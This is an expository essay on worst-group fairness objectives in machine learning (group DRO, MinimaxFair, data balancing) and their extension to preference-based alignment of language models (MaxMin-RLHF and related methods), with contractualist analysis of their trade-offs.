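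They prove that the method converges when losses are convex, but the number of steps in their bound grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Soma and colleagues draw groups according to their current weights instead of uniformly, and the number of steps in their bound grows at most in proportion to the number of groups. Going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies the steps by about 256 under the first bound and by at most 16 under the second. Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor.

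A simpler method would be to choose the groups' weights once and keep them fixed. Sagawa and colleagues show that for convex losses some fixed set of weights gives the worst-group solution, but a developer would have to solve the original problem to find it. For other losses there may be no such weights, as the earlier lottery example shows. Model P gave one group a loss of 0 and the other 0.4, Model Q did the reverse, and Model R gave everyone 0.25. Whatever the weights, P or Q has a weighted average loss of 0.2 or less, so no weighting selects R. MinimaxFair's learner also minimises a weighted average, so it would return a lottery over P and Q, and a developer who wanted a single model would never get R from it.

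When the loss is convex, the developer can avoid the lottery by averaging the predictions of all T models. If the models are straight lines and the loss is squared error, for example, the averaged prediction gives each person a loss no higher than her expected loss under the lottery.

### When every training loss is close to zero

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets. Two of them, Waterbirds and CelebA, contain pictures, and in CelebA the model predicts hair colour. The third, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

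With average-loss training, accuracy on new examples was 97.3 per cent overall and 60.0 per cent for the worst group on Waterbirds, 94.8 and 41.1 on CelebA, and 82.5 and 65.7 on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, in per cent, under different training settings, from the results in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

| Settings | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
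|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Default | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | **84.6** | **86.7** | |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | **86.0** | **88.3** | **77.7** |

At the default settings, group DRO brought a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds, almost none on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. "Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" reports these figures but says that group DRO brought no improvement at those settings.

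Group DRO did little on the other two datasets because the networks were large enough to fit almost every training example. Average-loss training got at least 99.9 per cent of the training examples right even in the worst group. As with the worst-person objective, a model that fits every example perfectly minimises both the average and the maximum loss. The regulator also stops changing the group weights when the losses reach zero, because it multiplies each weight by exp(η × 0), which is 1. The worst group's errors appeared only on new examples. A network can fit 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land by memorising them, but that doesn't help it classify new ones.

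The remedy is regularisation, which makes it harder for the model to fit the training data perfectly. One method adds a penalty to the loss for large internal numbers, which a network needs to memorise individual pictures. Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. The other method, early stopping, ends training before the network fits all the training data.

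When a model can't fit every training example, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2 per cent of the training pictures, so a model that misclassifies all of them loses only about 1.2 points of average accuracy. Under the strong penalty, the model trained on average loss classified 35.7 per cent of the worst group's training pictures correctly, while the model trained with group DRO classified 97.5 per cent correctly. The penalty also brought accuracy on new pictures much closer to accuracy on the training pictures.

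The rise from 21.3 to 84.6 per cent is a poor measure of the benefit of group DRO, because the penalty itself had made average-loss training much worse for this group. At the default settings, average-loss training was 60.0 per cent accurate on the group. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by about 25 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA over the better of the two average-loss models. On CelebA, average accuracy was 93.5 per cent with group DRO and the strong penalty, compared with 94.8 for average-loss training at the default settings. Stronger penalties didn't help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

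### Adding a margin for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, results on the training data are a less reliable guide for small groups than for large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on the training pictures, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a margin to each group's training loss:

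> group-adjusted objective: min over models m of [ max over groups g of ( L(m, g) + C/√n(g) ) ]

Here n(g) is the number of training examples in group g, and the developer chooses C by trying several values on data held back from training. The best value for Waterbirds was 2, which gives a margin of 2/√56 = 0.27 for the smallest group and 2/√3,498 = 0.03 for the largest. The smallest group therefore counts as worse off until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the largest group's.

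This raised worst-group accuracy on new pictures from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, cutting that group's error rate by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent, so the overall error rate nearly doubled. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Doubling C to 4 on Waterbirds overcorrected, improving results for small groups at the expense of larger ones.

The margin makes sense from a contractualist point of view because people complain about how the released model treats them, not about its training loss. The margin roughly corrects for the fact that a small group's training loss understates that complaint. But it can't make group DRO a method for protecting individuals. If the tenth speaker were a group of one, her margin with C = 2 would be 2/√1 = 2. She would almost always count as the worst group, however well the system recognized her speech, and training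 would concentrate on her recordings alone.

### Minimax fairness on social data

Diana and colleagues tested MinimaxFair on the Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,594 communities in the United States, grouped by the largest racial group in each. They trained a linear regression to predict the rate of violent crime. At the start of training, the mean squared error was 0.005 for mainly white communities and much higher for mainly black ones. The paper gives 0.3 for the latter, which is probably a misprint for 0.03, because crime rates in this dataset usually run from 0 to 1 and predicting 0.5 everywhere would give an error of at most 0.25. MinimaxFair reduced the highest group error to slightly under 0.02. Three groups ended with almost the same error, and the mainly white communities had a slightly lower one.

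The cases in this dataset are whole communities, so its results show only indirectly how a model might treat a person. The COMPAS data on reoffending cover individuals. Diana and colleagues trained on 4,904 defendants and protected both racial groups and groups defined by sex. With MinimaxFair, the worst group had an error rate of about 0.325, and other groups had rates as low as 0.295. A method that required equal error rates gave every group a rate between 0.38 and 0.39, which was higher than any group's rate under MinimaxFair.

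They also used the capped algorithm to limit false alarms. In the worst-affected group, the model with the lowest overall error wrongly predicted reoffending for about 37 per cent of the people who did not reoffend. With a cap of 5 per cent on false alarms, the overall error rate was 39 per cent. Eliminating false alarms, which a model can do by predicting that nobody will reoffend, raised the overall error rate to 44 per cent. A court that accepted the 5 per cent cap could therefore avoid most false alarms and still use a model that predicts some people will reoffend.

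However, Diana and colleagues calculated all these results on the same cases they used for training. As they say, this tests whether the algorithm finds the right solution. In two other experiments, they held back a quarter of the data for testing. One used hourly bicycle rentals grouped by season, and the other used internet connections grouped by type. Results for the rentals were nearly identical on new data. For internet connections, the highest group error rose from 0.0022 on the training data to 0.0029 on new data, and a different group had the highest error. These are good results for groups with thousands of cases each, but neither experiment used social groups.

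### Plain balancing

A developer can also correct for group size without a regulator, either by throwing away data from the larger groups until all groups are the same size or by drawing examples from every group equally often. Both amount to training with fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues tried the second method. Its worst-group accuracy came close to that of group DRO on two datasets, with 88.0 per cent against group DRO's 91.4 on Waterbirds and 83.3 against 88.9 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 per cent, compared with 77.7 for group DRO.

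Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison more thoroughly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran every combination five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
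|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | 85.6 | **89.1** | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Drawing groups equally often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | **72.0** | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | **86.9** | 87.1 | **78.0** | 69.9 | **80.5** |

On three of the four datasets, group DRO and the two balancing methods differed by no more than chance could explain. Discarding data worked remarkably well given how much it removed. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 pictures, so this method trained on only 224 (4 × 56) of the 4,795 available, and its training passes took about a seventh as long as group DRO's.

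The first row weakens the case for group DRO even more. It shows average-loss training reaching 85.5 per cent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7 per cent in Sagawa and colleagues' most careful comparison. On CelebA the figures were 79.7 and 47.8 per cent. Both teams tried several penalties and stopping times, but Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate (how far the model changes at each step) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses). Much of group DRO's original advantage on these two datasets seems to have come from comparing it with a poorly tuned alternative.

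How the developer selected the final model mattered more than the training method. When Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the worst group's accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average-loss training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding data. A developer who trains fifty models on average loss and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy is still applying the worst-group objective when choosing among them. So these results count against a particular training algorithm much more than against the objective. They also show that a developer needs group labels for the held-back data even if the training doesn't use them.

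MultiNLI was the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discarded too much data there. Only about 7 per cent of the training pairs have one of the negation words in the second sentence, so the shortcut is a fairly minor problem, but balancing leaves just 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can adjust the weights slightly and still use all the pairs.

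Discarding data can reduce error on the worst-performing group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, in data where extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group will usually contain more extreme examples, which pull the boundary in its favour. Cutting every group to the same size removes the larger group's advantage.

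Balancing is a different moral rule from the worst-group objective, even when the results are similar. It minimises the plain average of the groups' losses, so one group's gain can offset another's loss. For the recognisers, that average is (0.05 + 0.40) / 2 under A, (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 under B and (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 under C. All three equal 0.225, so a balanced objective ranks them equally. With twenty groups, lowering the loss by 0.01 for nineteen of them would outweigh raising it by 0.18 for the twentieth. Someone who balances the data and wants to claim to meet the worst-group standard must check the worst group's result, because the training doesn't directly minimise that group's loss.

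### Hospital patients and chest X-rays

The medical evidence is more discouraging for every method that changes the weights. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used American hospital records for five prediction tasks covering deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. The largest set of records covered 212,140 patients. They compared ordinary average-loss training with balanced sampling, training a separate model for each group, selecting models by their worst-group results, and five forms of group DRO. They defined the groups by race and ethnicity, sex or age.

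These methods rarely did better than average-loss training on all the patients together, for the worst group or any other. The exceptions were mostly in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. In predicting deaths, for example, balanced sampling reduced the average mismatch for black patients by 0.0035, from 0.0065. Applying group DRO to age groups often made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

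An objective that compares raw losses can concentrate on a group because its outcomes are harder to predict, as the age results illustrate. About 4.1 per cent of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6 per cent of those aged 30 to 45. Deaths were harder to predict among the older patients because they were less rare. A model that knew only each group's death rate would have an average logarithmic loss, the loss used in these experiments, of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. Group DRO would then concentrate on the older patients even if no model could do much better for them, as the worst-group objective did with the group that had noisy recordings. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss, which roughly measures shortfall instead of loss. Of the five forms of group DRO, this one did the least damage when they grouped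 patients by age.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, tested nine methods on two large collections of X-rays. None did better for the worst group than training on balanced data, and group DRO did not significantly improve results. Balancing the data sometimes beat average-loss training. Methods that equalized error rates across groups did so by making results worse for everyone.

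They also checked the labels used to train the models. A program had produced these by reading radiologists' reports and recording whether each one described a healthy chest. A radiologist reviewed 1,200 reports that the program had marked as describing a healthy chest and found that only 64.1 per cent did. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, which matched the pattern in the models' performance. Giving the oldest patients more weight in training would therefore partly mean giving more weight to wrong labels. A test that used the same labels couldn't show how well the model performed for these patients either.

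### When extra weight can help

Competition between groups explains these results fairly well. Changing the weights alters the result only when a model that is better for one group is worse for another. On Waterbirds, relying on the background helps on most pictures and hurts on the rest, so the groups compete. In the largest set of hospital records, the inputs included age, sex and race, and a flexible model could make different predictions for different groups. If one model is the best available for every group, every set of positive weights selects it. The remaining errors come from missing information, wrong labels or too few patients, none of which a regulator can fix. This is my interpretation, and Pfohl and colleagues caution that their use of large datasets and single attributes may have concealed benefits that would appear with smaller or more unequal groups.

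Comparisons from 2025 had similar results. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, extra weight helped when the groups isolated a shortcut. Group DRO made its large gain on the income data when the groups combined race with the correct answer, and high earners were rare. Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest that part of such a gain may come from correcting for the rarity of an answer. When they trained on average loss without group labels, balancing the answers alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent on average.

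There is less evidence for language models. Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both trained BERT, a pretrained model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards, to classify sentences. Group DRO's clearest advantage over balancing came on one of those tasks, so the medical results are no reason to rule it out for text. But this result is weak evidence about large models that write free-form answers, where there may be no single correct answer from which to compute a loss.

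For a speech recogniser, I would start with an average-loss model and a balanced one, and tune both for performance on the worst group among speakers held back from training. If that group still does badly, I would check its training loss to help decide what to try next. If the loss is high while the model serves other groups well, improving the fit for one group may worsen it for another, and group DRO is then worth the extra tuning. If the loss is already close to zero, giving the group more weight won't help until the developer adds regularisation, and recording more of its speakers may help more than reweighting or regularisation.

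## Applying the objective to people's conflicting preferences in language models

A developer can count a speech recogniser's errors because every recording has a correct transcript. A language model that gives advice or tells jokes has no such answer key, and people disagree about which of two replies is better. Developers usually train such a model on people's choices, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from a reference model, which has already learned from examples of good replies. They show people, known as annotators, pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. A second model learns to give every reply a number, called its reward, so that the difference between two rewards predicts people's choices:

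> probability of choosing reply y over reply z = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The developers then adjust the language model to write replies with high rewards, but penalise it for moving too far from the reference model:

> RLHF objective: max over models m of [ R(m) − β × KL(m) ]

R(m) is the average reward of m's replies, KL(m) measures how far m's reply probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

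A single reward for everyone favours the majority's preference. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators like long replies, 20 per cent like short ones, and each chooses their favourite kind nine times in ten. Long replies then win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores them about 1.05 higher than short ones. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.25, the trained model will write long replies 98.5 per cent of the time, even though 26 per cent of the annotators' choices favoured short ones.

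### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-group objective to this problem. They begin by proving a lower limit on how badly a pooled reward serves a group. A group's alignment gap is the penalised reward it would get from a model trained for it alone, minus what it gets from the shared model, with both measured by the group's own reward. This is a shortfall, not a level. Their limit has the form

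> alignment gap for group g ≥ c × ε × (1 − s) / β²

where s is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its choices differ from other people's, and c collects several technical constants. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so in an 80–20 split the limit is four times as high for the minority. (The proof outline squares the difference between the rewards, so ε × (1 − s) should probably be squared too, and the ratio would then be 16.) With more groups, the theorem covers only a group whose preferences stand out from the rest.

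Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result shows only that one pooled reward can't serve everyone well. They point out that learning a separate reward for each group doesn't close the gaps by itself, because everyone still gets the same language model. If two groups want incompatible replies, any single model leaves at least one of them with a gap, and the developer has to decide how to divide the shortfall between them.

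Since developers rarely know which annotators belong together, the method sorts them by their choices:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices taken together.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

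If an annotator makes three choices, and one reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 while another gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the products are 0.504 and 0.072, and the annotator joins the first cluster. The developer then trains the language model on a maximin objective:

> MaxMin-RLHF: max over models m of [ min over groups g of R(m, g) − β × KL(m) ]

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

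A small experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and the rest preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This is an easy case because the same review can please both groups.

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. They compared three pairs of groups with different preferences, with 30 simulated users per group for training and 10 for testing. The clustering method, set to find two clusters, sorted every user correctly after four rounds. A single reward model became much less accurate for the smaller group as the imbalance grew. In one pair, when the groups were equal in size, it predicted 66.8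 per cent of one group's choices and 70.4 per cent of the other's. At ten to one, its accuracy for the minority fell below chance, with 42.0 per cent of their choices predicted correctly, compared with 71.6 per cent of the majority's.

The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their replies with the original model's on 50 prompts. For each pair of groups, the table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won when judged by each group's tastes. The group that was larger in the skewed data is listed first.

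| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF's training data seem to have contained equal numbers from each group, so the 1:1 row is a fairer comparison than the 10:1 row, which makes the method look very good. Compared with the 1:1 row, the lower of the two win rates rose by 5.5 points in Pair 1, 0.8 in Pair 2 and 2.9 in Pair 3. With 50 prompts, the smaller gains could easily be chance.

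### Small minorities and scarce comparisons

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF when the minority is also scarce in the training data. In their version of the film-review task, the minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. The objective does not depend on a group's size, but a group with few comparisons gets an inaccurate reward model, and increasing that model's reward may not help the group's members.

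The proposed remedy is to have the groups' reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, with a small separate part for each group. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true scores reached 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
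| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | | | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

In the mathematics task, the majority wanted brief correct solutions and the minority wanted long explanations in a Socratic style. Sharing helped the minority when it was very small but hurt it once it had enough comparisons of its own. The researchers also gave the two groups a common preference in each task (brevity in one, correctness in the other), which their method exploits. A minority with little in common with the majority would presumably gain less.

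Even with adequate data, training to maximise the lowest group reward may not be the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) studies RLHF when each group's data stay with a separate organisation. Taking the minimum of the groups' rewards gave fairly even results, but the worst-served group consistently scored lower than under the paper's own method, which adjusts during training how it combines the rewards.

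Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without a reward model. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which more often stands for an unrelated training algorithm.) They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and minimise the highest loss of any group:

> L(m, g) = mean over group g's comparisons of log(1 + exp(−β × h))
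>
> where h = log[ m(chosen) / ref(chosen) ] − log[ m(rejected) / ref(rejected) ]

Here m(chosen) is the probability that model m writes the reply the person chose, and ref(chosen) is the same probability under the reference model. The loss falls as training makes chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones. As in group DRO, training increases the weight of groups with high losses. Ramesh and colleagues report much better results for the worst-served groups on a collection of opinions from around the world. They concede that the objective may be too conservative and also try a compromise between it and average-loss training.

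As with noisy recordings, a high loss may be unavoidable. If a group's members split evenly over every pair of replies, no model can get the group's loss below 0.69. If 95 per cent of them prefer the same reply in each pair, the loss can fall to 0.20. The objective will therefore concentrate on the divided group even when no model could reduce its loss further.

Their more important change is to put the group's label in the prompt, so the model can learn to write long replies for people who like them and short replies for people who don't. This removes much of the conflict that a maximin rule would otherwise have to resolve. Conflict remains where everyone must get the same reply, as on a public information page, or where a reply to one person affects another.

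### Rewards without a common scale

A maximin rule has to compare rewards across groups, but people's choices don't put those rewards on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices only from differences between rewards, so adding 4 to all of a group's rewards leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling the rewards does change the predictions, but a developer can cancel the effect by assuming that the group's choices are half as sensitive to differences in reward.

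The next example has two groups and two language models, V and W, and omits the penalty. Group 1 gets a reward of 6 from V and 4 from W, while Group 2 gets 7 from V and 10 from W. The table shows the results of applying two rules as the developer rescales Group 1's rewards.

| Group 1's rewards | Under V (Group 1, Group 2) | Under W (Group 1, Group 2) | Highest minimum reward | Smallest largest shortfall |
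|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 6, 7 | 4, 10 | V | W |
| With 4 added | 10, 7 | 8, 10 | W | W |
| Doubled | 12, 7 | 8, 10 | W | V |

At first, Group 1 is worse off than Group 2 under V, and maximin selects V. After the developer adds 4 to Group 1's rewards, Group 2 is worse off than Group 1 under V, and maximin selects W, even though no one's preferences or annotations have changed. A claim to have helped the worst-off group therefore means little until the developer explains how the groups' rewards were made comparable.

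Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out part of the problem. If one reward is lower than all the others for every reply, it largely dictates the result. They therefore adjust each reward before comparing them:

> adjusted reward of reply y = r(y) − β × log[ mean over the reference model's replies z of exp(r(z) / β) ]

They subtract the highest penalised reward that any model could earn on that prompt. This turns maximin into minimax regret, although they present it as normalisation. The adjusted objective selects the model whose largest alignment gap is smallest, and that gap is the quantity in MaxMin-RLHF's impossibility theorem. Adding a constant to a group's rewards no longer has any effect, but doubling them still does, as the last row of the table shows.

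The adjustment also makes training cheaper. Wang and colleagues train one language model for each set of preferences and then mix them, instead of running reinforcement learning on the combined objective:

> mixed model's probability of a reply ∝ m₁(reply)^w₁ × m₂(reply)^w₂ × …

The weights w add up to 1, and a short search finds the best ones. If one model gives two possible replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the mixture with equal weights gives 0.6 and 0.4.

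They compared the result with MaxMin-RLHF on Qwen 2.5-7B, judging replies by how helpful, harmless and humorous they were. With a strong penalty, the mixture's lowest win rate against the reference model was 53.1 per cent, compared with 46.1 for MaxMin-RLHF. With a weak penalty, the figures were 46.3 and 44.6, so both methods left the model less helpful than before training. The objective in this test protected three qualities of a reply rather than people, so the result is evidence about an algorithm but provides little evidence about fairness between people.

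Another common adjustment subtracts each reward's average and divides by its spread. This removes the effect of doubling a reward, but it treats all groups as if they cared equally overall about which replies they get. A group that barely minds would then count as much as one that finds a bad reply humiliating.

In a lemma, Mukherjee and colleagues instead identify the worst-off group as the one whose ideal model would spread its probability most widely over possible replies. This can't be true of rewards in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its average reward but not its ideal model. If a developer normalised rewards so that the lemma did hold, maximin would favour the groups with the least definite preferences, who may have the least to complain about.

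A method from October 2026 avoids comparing groups altogether. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, judge each group's result against the best it could have had from any fixed mix of replies. The ratio between the two is the group's distortion, so 1 means that the group did as well as under that mix. The model can see which groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. With enough comparisons, no group's distortion need exceed

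> (b/2) × (exp(b) + 1) / (exp(b) − 1)

where b measures how closely people's choices follow their preferences. The limit is about 1.08 when b is 1, and about 2.53 when b is 5. It rises because people who always choose the reply they like better reveal nothing about how much better they like it. The limit is much tighter for groups whose members share a favourite reply.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that ignores groups. The method's goal resembles Rothblum and Yona's goal of matching the best model for every group. It is a better standard for preference data than maximin because nobody has to decide whether one group's 6 is worse than another's 7. But it assumes that everyone's benefits lie between 0 and 1 and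 that b is the same for all, so that benefits can be averaged within a group. Different people's rewards must therefore still be compared within each group, where one member's gain can cancel another's loss.

### Clusters as parties

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from a rule in Amartya Sen's work on social choice. They state the rule as maximising the lowest utility of any individual, but their formula maximises the lowest average utility of any cluster of people. An algorithm forms the clusters, so no one has to check who is in each one.

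The method assigns every annotator to a cluster, even if none fits well. The experiments used two kinds of simulated user and two clusters, so the fit was very good. With five kinds of real annotator and two clusters, some rewards would not accurately describe anyone's preferences. An annotator whose preferences match neither cluster would join the closer one and have little influence on its reward. The objective would then not take her complaint into account, even though the developer had recorded all her choices.

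The same substitution is possible in *Bounded Morality*, because the "individuals" in its contractualist minimum are whatever units the decision-maker represents. A unit may combine several people, whom the decision-maker must then treat alike. The paper's content-moderation example has two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. If moderators treat the extremists and the connector as one unit, they can no longer choose the better long-run policy of sanctioning only the extremists. The connector would have a strong complaint about being punished for her association with the extremists, but the minimum doesn't include it because she is no longer represented separately.

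*Bounded Morality* also associates contractualism with considering a few parties in great depth. The paper calls its summaries of moral theories schematic, and this summary describes how people deliberate when time is short. But it shouldn't guide the design of an objective, because leaving out a standpoint to save computation can change the result of Scanlon's test.

### Preferences for harming others

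In speech recognition, a high loss usually means that the system has served a speaker badly. But a chatbot's reply may receive a low reward because someone wanted it to insult another person and it didn't. Suppose one group of annotators enjoys replies that demean a religious minority. The table shows average rewards under three models, assuming that the reward scales are comparable.

| Model | Hostile group | Targeted group | Lowest |
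|---|---|---|---|
| Never insults the minority | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sometimes insults it | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.5** |
| Often insults it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Maximin selects the model that sometimes insults the minority, because the hostile group is the worst-off group when there are no insults. This gives the hostile group something close to a veto over civil replies. Maximin protects small groups by disregarding group size, but for the same reason a few hundred trolls would have as much influence as a million. With a single pooled reward, they would at least have little influence while their numbers were small.

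Scanlon's test gives a different result because it rules out unreasonable objections before comparing the strength of the rest. Members of the targeted group can reasonably object to being insulted, whereas members of the hostile group object only because they want others to be insulted, which gives those others no reason to accept it. If we set aside the hostile group's objection, no one has a serious complaint against the civil model. Utilitarians have faced the same difficulty, and John Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice from the preferences he added up.

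A developer who wants to imitate Scanlon here needs a rule for which complaints count. The developer could count only people's preferences about their own treatment. This would exclude the hostile group, but applied crudely, it would also exclude someone who doesn't want a chatbot to teach strangers to make poison. Her complaint is reasonable because the strangers might poison her. The rule would therefore have to include burdens that a person bears because of what the model does for somebody else.

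Comparisons alone don't show why an annotator rejected a reply. Two annotators may reject the same reply about a religion, one because it gets the religion's history wrong and the other because it is too polite. Their choices look identical in the data. To tell them apart, the developer would have to ask at least some annotators for their reasons. This takes longer, and hostile annotators can disguise theirs.

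It may be easier to filter models instead of complaints. The developer could rule out any model that degrades people or helps to injure them, then apply maximin to the rest. Rawls likewise put the basic liberties before the difference principle. In the example, the developer would discard the two models that insult the minority, and the hostile group's low reward would no longer affect the choice.

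Either filter gives a lot of power to whoever sets it. If the developer decides, it can call a complaint unreasonable because addressing it would be expensive. If annotators decide by majority vote, the majority regains the control that maximin was meant to remove. A majority that finds a minority's dialect unprofessional might well dismiss complaints about a chatbot that corrects it. It is safer to judge objections by what they are about, never by who makes them, to publish the criteria before training, and to let people outside the company hear appeals. A doubtful complaint should still count if it is about how the person making it is treated.

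### Incentives to misreport

Annotators who know how the developer will use their choices can also exaggerate their preferences. In the example with V and W, suppose each model always gives one fixed reply. An honest member of Group 1 would choose V's reply over W's 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. If the group's members chose V's reply 98 per cent of the time, the inferred difference would double to 4. The rule that minimises the largest shortfall would then switch from W to V, as Group 1 wanted.

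Maximin has a similar weakness if people state their rewards directly. Group 2 gets 7 from V and 10 from W, so it prefers W. Maximin selects V if everyone reports honestly. But if Group 2 claims to get only 3 from V, the lowest reported reward under V falls below the lowest under W, which is 4, and maximin selects W.

Exaggeration can also affect an average, but a group's influence on the average depends on its size. If Group 2 were 1 per cent of the population, the average reward would be about 6 under V and 4 under W, whether the group reported 7 or 3 for V. Under maximin, a group that small can change the outcome for everyone. Clustering may increase the temptation to exaggerate, since a small set of annotators who coordinate unusual answers could form one of only two clusters, with everyone else grouped in the other. Developers could reduce the risk by checking that annotators are separate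 people and testing whether their choices match how they react when they use the system.

### Starting from justification to people

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would start from what people could justify to one another rather than from a table of rewards. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI systems with principles that result from a fair process for dealing with the claims of people who hold different values. They argue that following the user's intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless isn't enough, because these standards leave too much undecided when a system affects several people and don't explain why those people should accept what it does.

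Participants in such a process can consider reasons, so they could dismiss the hostile group's objection without measuring its disappointment. They also don't need a common scale of reward, although they still have to judge which burdens are heavier. The process can't guarantee that everyone with a complaint takes part. Scanlon's test also counts the objections of people who don't take part, so a developer who uses a fair process would still need to look for people whom the resulting principles serve badly.

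Reaching agreement on every decision would also be far too slow. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach, using less demanding methods where these are accurate enough. A system might follow an accepted rule in a routine case, and try to work out what the affected people would agree to when the rule fits badly or the stakes are high. The weak point of this approach is the choice of method, because a system can mistake a case for routine when it has overlooked the one person its decision will hurt.

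### What people judge to be a good compromise

Levine had earlier helped to test whether people's own judgements of compromise look utilitarian or contractualist. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose among three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The proposals might cut waiting times, for example, or the cost of a visit. The researchers compared the choices with two rules. The utilitarian rule adds up the groups' benefits. The rule they call contractualist is the Nash product, from the theory of bargaining, which multiplies them:

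| Proposal | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of 1, 101 and 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Benefits of 51, 51 and 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

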